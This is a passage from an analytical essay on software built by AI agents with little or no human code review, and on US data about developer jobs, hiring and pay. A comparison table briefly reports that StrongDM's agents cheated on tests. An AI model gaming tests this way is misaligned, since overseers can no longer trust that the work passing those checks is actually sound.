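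That works well for faults like the double charge, since a replica of a card company's computer could stall halfway through every payment. But somebody still has to think of the scenario, and a replica built from public documentation won't include behavior that the documentation leaves out, such as one bank's slow responses at night. Averages are also a risky way to judge this kind of software. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, says that the team's product helps manage users' permissions. Such a product could satisfy users 99.99% of the time, and so score very well, even if it let a former employee in the rest of the time.

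Willison visited in October 2025 and saw the replicas working, with simulated employees asking for access to them. The team has since published one program of about 32,000 lines, which outsiders can inspect. But McCarthy reports no figures for faults or security incidents, so readers can't compare the method with ordinary review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't ready for software made this way, because the method disrupts the usual ways of deciding who is responsible for what a program does.

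McCarthy also says a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison thinks the method is much less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer. The method may not have to cost that much. The professor's Claude subscriptions cost $2,000 for 12 weeks, or about $24 a day, though subscriptions are often cheaper than paying for the same use directly.

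*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team banned handwritten code and made human review optional, with agents doing nearly all of the reviewing. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* makes the stronger claim that the team had no human code review at all. Lopopolo says that three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, producing roughly a million lines, including tests and documentation. By his figures, each engineer merged 3.5 pull requests a day, averaging almost 670 lines each. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly six hours a day.

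When OpenAI's team stopped reading code, the human bottleneck moved to trying out the software, which is the work that a user with taste is supposed to keep. The team therefore taught Codex to operate the program and read its logs and measurements. Given a bug report, an agent can now record a video of the failure, fix it, record the repaired version and merge the change. Luu's experience suggests that such videos are useful only if they show the real program, and OpenAI's agents do at least run a complete copy of it.

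The agents also copied bad patterns from existing code. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences as rules and set other agents to look for violations and propose repairs. Most of these repairs take a person less than a minute to review, so somebody still looks at some of the code. Lopopolo says the team also had to impose a strict architecture early on, which companies usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers.

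| | The professor | StrongDM | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 | 3 | 3, later 7 |
| Period | 12 weeks | About 7 months | 5 months |
| Human reading | Almost none | Forbidden | Optional |
| Main checks | Project-specific rules, tests, generated inputs | Hidden scenarios, replicas of outside services | Agent reviewers, rules about structure, agents operating the program |
| Failures reported | Eroding structure, documents that lost their meaning | Agents cheating on tests | Bad patterns spreading, a day a week of cleaning up |
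| Rate of faults reaching users | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that it took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, though nobody built a handwritten version for comparison. He says that the product breaks and gets fixed, but doesn't say how often. He also says that the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. That uncertainty matters because all three projects were new, while most engineers work on old programs. The design of Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose its coherence.

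### Still reading the changes

James Russo, who leads an engineering team at the video software company HeyGen, still reads the code his agents write. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (Russo, 2026), he says he hasn't written implementation code by hand for at least a year and doesn't personally know anyone who still does. He usually has five to ten agent sessions open, for documents and data analysis as well as code. He often first sees the code when an agent opens a pull request, and he reads it as he would a colleague's.

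He makes the reading manageable by agreeing with the agent beforehand how to split the work into small changes. He rarely reads the agent's planning document. Instead, he reads its summary in the chat and corrects whatever doesn't match his expectations. He still checks all of the code.

Russo thinks the best models come close to a senior engineer on limited, well-described work, but he finds them bad at noticing when existing code needs reorganising rather than another change on top. The professor found much the same weakness in his agents and dealt with it by adding automatic checks after the code's structure had started to deteriorate. Someone reviewing the code could notice the problem in the first pull request. But Russo doesn't count how often his reviews catch a fault that the tests missed, so his account can't show whether reviewing is worth the time. It does show that an engineer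 can produce more code than ever, by his own estimate, without giving up review.

### What Anthropic's staff would hand over

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, followed by interviews with 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

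That last figure is less precise than it sounds. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to "estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". The lowest of the five ranges they could choose was 0–20%, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate almost a fifth. Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others took it to allow light checking. "Work" includes meetings and planning as well as code. The survey also didn't ask whether people read the code Claude wrote.

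Anthropic has since made the figure sound more general by writing, in a report on trends in agentic coding, that "developers" can fully delegate only 0 to 20% of their tasks. The finding applied to most of a sample of staff at one AI company, who used Claude Opus 4 and older models that have long been superseded.

In interviews, staff said they handed over work that was easy to check, dull, or low-stakes, such as code they would soon throw away. They kept design and decisions that needed what several called taste, but they expected that boundary to keep moving. One security engineer described a solution of Claude's as clever in a dangerous way, the sort of thing a talented junior might propose, and thought only someone with experience would see the problem. Another person estimated that at least 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code. In the summer of 2025, these staff were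 still reviewing code, and most had not yet moved into the user role.

The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a larger survey, in which Anthropic asked about 9,700 users of its products how many of their tasks AI could handle. Around 33% said 30 to 60%, another 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said all of them. These results don't establish the title's claim, because the combined 51% includes everyone who said at least 30%. The share who thought AI could do half their work or more is somewhere between 18% and 51%. The survey also asked what AI could do, which may be much more than users would let it do unchecked.

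### Faster delivery and more repairs

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) comes closest to showing, across the industry, whether software has become less reliable as agents write more of it. DORA, a research group at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers between 13 June and 21 July 2025. It measures the throughput and instability of software delivery. *Throughput* combines how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a bad release. *Instability* combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made because something broke.

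People who used AI more reported higher throughput and higher instability. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI to worse results on both. Instability is a share of releases, so the two increases multiply. If a team goes from 100 releases a month to 200, and the share that need urgent repair rises from 5% to 6%, its urgent repairs rise from five a month to 12.

The effect is modest, since DORA's chart of standardised estimates stops at 0.2. Its cause is also uncertain. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's explanation that the estimates compare what two people would report if they had the same traits, processes and surroundings but used AI to different degrees. That removes some distortions but not all, because a team in trouble may turn to AI for help. DORA also doesn't include code reading among the ten outcomes it measures, so the extra failures could come from teams that stopped reading code or from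 teams whose reviewers rushed.

These results predate the agents that won over many developers in late 2025. In 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI, but according to InfoQ (2026), its warning about instability draws on the 2025 research. DORA (2026) forecasts that most organisations will go through a temporary dip in productivity and stability before they benefit.

Newer data suggest some of the instability has eased. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) summarises data from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams. At the start of the year, agents' code was overwhelming many teams with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate for runs on teams' main copies of their code had recovered from a five-year low, in a sample of more than 22 million runs. But most teams weren't delivering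 any faster, because they were starting much more work than they could review and integrate.

Spotify is also dealing with a large increase in code changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. These are all ways of judging code by its outcomes. A company can strengthen them while keeping human review, and they would help it give up that review later.

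Reports of overloaded reviewers are indirect evidence about how many teams have given up reading code, since a queue for human review can form only where people still review. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) describes pressure on reviewers that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, reported in October. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) cites a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026, as support for his view that agents produce code faster than developers can read it. Most professional teams probably still require a person to approve changes, though people can approve a change without reading it. Awan found that reviews were becoming shallower even in projects without agents.

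Developers' own estimates of how much time they save are less informative. In Atlassian's annual survey, the share who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The agents improved greatly over that year, so the actual savings probably didn't fall that much. Developers may have forgotten how long the work took without agents and now compare this year's agents with last year's. Time spent correcting agents may also have grown, and engineering leaders reported more of it than developers did. METR's first trial had already shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

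### Whose experience gets published

One successful project without code review shows that such projects can succeed, however unusual the people involved, but not how often they do. Suppose 100 teams stop reading code, and ten succeed while 90 fail. If half of the successful teams write about it, but only one in 30 of the others, readers will find five success stories and three failures, so the method will appear to work more often than not.

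Companies that sell AI or software tools have an interest in the success stories. OpenAI sells Codex, and StrongDM's account of its factory links to a page of the team's own products. Other sources have reasons to report problems. CircleCI sells automatic checks, so it benefits if people worry about agents' code. Tavantzis and colleagues were looking for lost understanding, so it is not surprising that they found it. Anthropic's staff gave their names on the questionnaire, which may have discouraged complaints about Claude, but most of them still gave the lowest possible answer on delegation.

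The people in the reports are also unusually experienced. The professor had spent 16 years learning what goes wrong in software, and StrongDM's team included the company's technical head. Davis and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether people without such experience could get similar results. The reports support the claim that expert engineers can stop reading the code for some new software, but they don't show that the clinic's manager could direct the agents instead. They also don't include any test of whether the engineers can still explain what they built, so cognitive debt could be growing unnoticed.

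A small team couldn't show whether human review matters, even if it reported its results with complete honesty. Suppose again that one change in 200 has a serious fault after automatic checks, and that a human reviewer would notice a quarter of these faults. In 1,500 changes, the number that OpenAI's team merged, about 7.5 serious faults would reach users without review and about 5.6 with it. Luck could easily produce a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of review, a company would need to randomly assign roughly 44,000 changes to human review and 44,000 to no review, so that the riskier ones didn't all go to the reviewers. Only a very large company could run such a trial, and the trial would have to exclude any software that could seriously hurt someone.

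## Employment, hiring and pay

Few companies could run a trial that large, but payrolls, government surveys and job advertisements already cover millions of workers. These sources can show whether employers want fewer software engineers, but not whether the engineers still read code. Most of the good data are American, and they are easy to misread because each source defines a software job differently.

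By one count, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, puts the increase since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 at more than 400,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers gives a lower figure of 1,687,890 for May 2025, according to a copy on officeblues.pages.dev. That is up 2% from about 1,654,440 in May 2024, according to bls-wages.pages.dev's *Software Developers salary*. The survey leaves out the self-employed, which probably explains part of the difference between the two counts. It also averages three years of responses, so it would be slow to show a sudden fall.

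Fortune (2025) reported in March that the number of American "computer programmers" had dropped to its lowest since 1980, about half its peak of more than 700,000 in the early 2000s. In official statistics, this is a narrow category, mainly for people who turn someone else's design into code, and by 2022 software developers outnumbered them almost five to one. The decline fits the first meaning of "obsolete", the end of typing code by hand, but most of it happened before ChatGPT was released.

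Developers' pay hasn't fallen either. The American median was $135,980 in May 2025, up 2.2% from a year earlier, which roughly matched inflation. The average was $148,100, more than twice the $69,770 for all American workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Pay rose slightly faster for lower-paid developers that year, by 2.1% at the 25th percentile and 1.8% at the 75th. If agents were making senior engineers more valuable and juniors less so, as Autor and Thompson expect, pay should be spreading out instead. But these figures predate the agents that won over so many developers in late 2025.

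### How growth "nearly halved"

Growth in the number of coding jobs has slowed sharply, and news reports have misreported by how much. A headline in The Decoder said that growth in American programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT. 商傳媒's *ChatGPT衝擊* (2026), a Taiwanese report, said the same and seemed to credit researchers at Stanford, but the analysis comes from *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) by Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board.

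They define "coders" as people in the ten American occupations where programming skill matters most, which together make up about 3.7% of employment. Software developers are the largest group, but the definition also includes physicists and people who program machine tools.

| Where coders work | Annual growth before ChatGPT | Annual growth since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
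| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Growth across all industries therefore fell by about four fifths. "Halved" fits only the bottom row, where few of the workers are coders.

Part of the slowdown came from the industries rather than the occupation, since a software publisher that stops growing also stops hiring accountants. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how coder employment would have grown if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. Measured against that benchmark, growth was still about three percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT. Over three years, starting from 5.8 million coders, that comes to

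5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.3 million,

or roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders will have found other work, and some may write code there under a different job title. The Decoder passed on this warning but also described programmer employment as falling by three points a year, when it was still rising by about 1%.

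The estimate is somewhat fragile. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, around half of the results lost statistical significance. A test for when the trend changed also gave June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. They suspect this date reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI, because the gap didn't widen much until mid-2024. That is plausible, but it means the dates alone can't establish the cause.

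### The Stanford payroll study

Total employment can hold steady while one group's prospects collapse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such a group in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists followed firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, as rated by GPT-4. The most exposed group includes software developers, as well as accountants, receptionists and chief executives. They then tracked employment in each group by age.

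The August 2026 revision found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs were lost. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

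On the simpler measure, the gap has grown by four points since July 2025, when it was 15%. The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a figure of 13%, but that came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so using it as the starting point overstates the growth by two points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, adds that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the details of the model.

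The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, moved similarly in exposed and other occupations. Two further patterns point towards AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and there was no such pattern where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Young workers in the most exposed jobs also did worst in the states that use Claude most.

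Brynjolfsson and his co-authors nonetheless call their results descriptive, and their own checks support that caution. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to nine points, which is only weakly significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, which would favor the smaller figure. But if AI is best at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

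The groups had also diverged before generative AI became popular. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 put exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only two in the American Community Survey, and a gap that small could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, so it casts less doubt on the payroll figures for software.

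Rising American interest rates, which began to climb in March 2022, are another possible explanation. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be the least sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity changed the 18-point gap by only a tenth of a point, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This evidence is good but incomplete. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected technology companies. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* also reports that, after adjusting for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain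 at least part of the earlier fall.

### Developers under 26

The 19% gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely changed when the researchers excluded every computer occupation. Programmers therefore don't account for the gap, and the 19% is not a figure for software developers.

商傳媒 reports that employment among American developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (2026) gives the same percentage but puts the start of the fall in 2024. The earlier start is more likely, because the Stanford charts measure changes from November 2022. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online dashboard still showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for those slightly older, and growth for everyone else.

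Young developers have therefore done worse than exposed young workers in general, but it's harder to say why, because the payroll study rules out some explanations by leaving developers out. In 2022, a change in American tax law stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. The researchers found the same age pattern after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, so the tax change can't explain what happened to young receptionists, though it could still explain part of what happened to young programmers. The pattern also holds in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, which counts against outsourcing as a general cause. But programming is unusually easy to do from another country, so outsourcing may still have affected young developers.

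For a while after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. That may only mean that companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the younger group's average pay.

### Job listings and new graduates

Vacancies respond faster than employment, and software vacancies have been recovering. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that American software listings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while listings of all kinds fell by 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their February 2020 level. Software's share of listings also rose in most of the other large economies that Indeed examined, but not in Germany or France.

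Indeed describes this as a recovery for senior people who know AI, because senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. The 71% is close to the senior share of all American software listings, which was 69.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Only 4.5% of listings were for entry-level roles. If both analyses define "senior" in the same way, the recovery hardly changed the share of listings that were for senior roles.

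The larger shift came earlier, and was mostly from mid-level to senior jobs. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of American technology listings rose by nine percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. The entry-level share was so small to begin with that a one-point drop matters, and companies recruit many graduates through internships that never appear on job sites. Still, AI replacing beginners doesn't explain why the mid-level share fell most.

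*AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that entry-level listings for computing and mathematical jobs in New York City have fallen by 49% since 2022. That year was near the peak of a hiring boom, so listings would be down even if the market had only returned to normal.

New computing graduates are having a hard time finding work. The Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts unemployment among recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have jobs. The article attributes part of this to the large number of students who chose computing during the boom. A small increase in the number of graduates can raise the unemployment rate considerably. If 100 graduates compete for 95 jobs, 5% are unemployed.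 With two more graduates and no more jobs, the rate rises to 6.9%.

### Firms that buy AI

Testing whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring juniors requires data on individual firms, not just occupations. In June 2026, the corporate card provider Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs matched AI spending to staff records for January 2021 to February 2026 at 21,559 American firms. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that heavy spenders on AI increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change, according to PYMNTS's *Heavy AI Spenders Are Adding Workers, Not Cutting Them*.

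These results cover all entry-level staff, so they don't show that the firms hired more junior programmers. If juniors started at 20% of a firm's staff, the two growth rates would raise their share to only about 20.4%. The firms also chose how much to spend. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to buy AI tools and hire people in the same year, whether or not the tools create any work. Christopher reports in *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* that Ramp's lead economist thinks firms want young people who are used to AI. That could be true, but growing firms would probably have hired young people anyway.

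Other comparisons of firms give conflicting results. In an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI while senior employment hardly changed. Raymond and Dillon similarly found that firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer juniors for code-heavy roles. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the Stanford payroll study, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

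AI could still be the cause despite the Danish result, which looks like strong evidence against it. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that firms are cutting hiring in exposed occupations whether or not they use AI. An employer who expects agents to do junior work next year has a reason not to hire a junior now, because dismissing people later is unpleasant and expensive. If many employers think this way, AI could reduce hiring even at firms that have barely tried it. This theory is hard to test, because a fall in hiring at firms that don't use AI would also count as evidence for it.

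### Causes other than AI

Over-hiring during the pandemic is the best rival explanation for the slowdown in total employment. American software publishers increased their staff by about 10% a year between early 2020 and late 2022, then hardly at all. Crane and Soto find that by mid-2025, employment in industries with many coders was about where pre-pandemic growth would have put it. Over-hiring can also hurt juniors most, because companies that want to shrink without dismissals stop recruiting, and people looking for a first job depend entirely on recruitment. But a correction should end once employment is back to normal, and the gap for exposed young workers has kept growing. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that AI didn't cause the bust in technology hiring but might be slowing the recovery, which seems about right.

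Higher interest rates may have started some of the cuts, especially at companies that relied on cheap financing, but they don't explain the later divergence well. The surplus of graduates explains part of their unemployment, but it can't by itself explain why companies employ fewer young developers, because more applicants would normally make hiring easier and cheaper.

Offshoring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. If a company closed its graduate programme in Chicago and hired the same number of beginners in Bangalore, American data would look as though junior work had disappeared. Researchers at the New York Fed argue that remote work is more closely linked than AI to young graduates' troubles, and a company that has learned to manage people remotely can hire them anywhere. Payroll records from India or Poland would help settle this, because offshoring should raise junior hiring there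 while AI should reduce it.

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. By the end of May 2026, employers had attributed 87,714 American job cuts to AI, or 22% of the year's total, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing* (Ellison, 2026). These figures cover every occupation and rely on the reasons employers chose to give. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 has an incentive to blame AI when explaining layoffs to investors. AI no doubt caused some of the cuts, but layoffs can't explain the Stanford gap, which comes from hiring.

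AI has probably reduced the hiring of young American developers. The age pattern, the continued widening of the gap and the link with automated tasks are hard to explain together without it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and it could be well under half of the 20% fall.

### What users with taste would do to these figures

The forecast that developers will become users with taste implies different things for jobs depending on which sense of "taste" matters. The table compares three versions of the forecast with two rivals.

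| Account | Juniors | Seniors | Product roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste as technical judgement | Fewer jobs | More valuable | Little change |
| Taste as predicting what others will value | Fewer coding jobs, more openings for people who know customers | Lose their advantage in pay | More jobs, better pay |
| Taste as personal preference | Fewer jobs | Fewer jobs | Fewer jobs, as customers direct agents themselves |
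| Agents write the code and engineers still review it | Fewer jobs | More valuable | Little change |
| Correction after the pandemic boom | Fewer jobs until it ends | Little change | Fewer jobs until it ends |

The American data fit the first and fourth rows best, since young developers have fared worse while older ones have gained jobs and kept their pay. The payroll study also found that experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. But the predictions in those two rows are the same, even though engineers stop reviewing code in one and do little else in the other. The last row also fits fairly well, if AI made the correction worse for beginners.

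The fall in junior employment came too early to be good evidence that developers had become users. According to Tech Times UK, GitHub reported in October 2026 that agents took part in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. By September 2025, employment of the youngest developers had already dropped by nearly 20%, so most of that drop happened when people still wrote or read nearly all the code. Mass abandonment of code review can't have contributed to it, though autocomplete, chat and the expectation of better tools may have.

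Product roles would be more useful evidence, but the statistics barely show them. The US occupational classification has no separate category for software product managers, and a designer who starts shipping code with an agent still counts as a designer. Some new work may also be outside the software industry. The Associated Press describes Jack Zemke, a computer science graduate who sent hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him as an "evangelist" for AI. If many small firms are creating jobs like that, the growth could be hard to find in any count of developers.

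The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American jobs for developers and software testers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. That is just under 1% a year, close to the recent growth rate of coders' jobs and far below the rate before ChatGPT.

Senior engineers' pay would be a better test of the competing accounts than juniors' difficulties, which get most of the attention but which nearly every account predicts. If nobody needs to understand how software is implemented any more, experienced engineers should gradually lose their pay advantage over product managers who can't program, and employers should begin to offer people without technical training jobs that now require it. If somebody still has to read the code, that pay advantage should last or grow. The job site Indeed could look for early signs by counting how many of its listings involve reviewing agents' code and how many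 involve only directing the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of American software listings already mentioned AI in April 2026, but a mention of AI could mean either kind of work.
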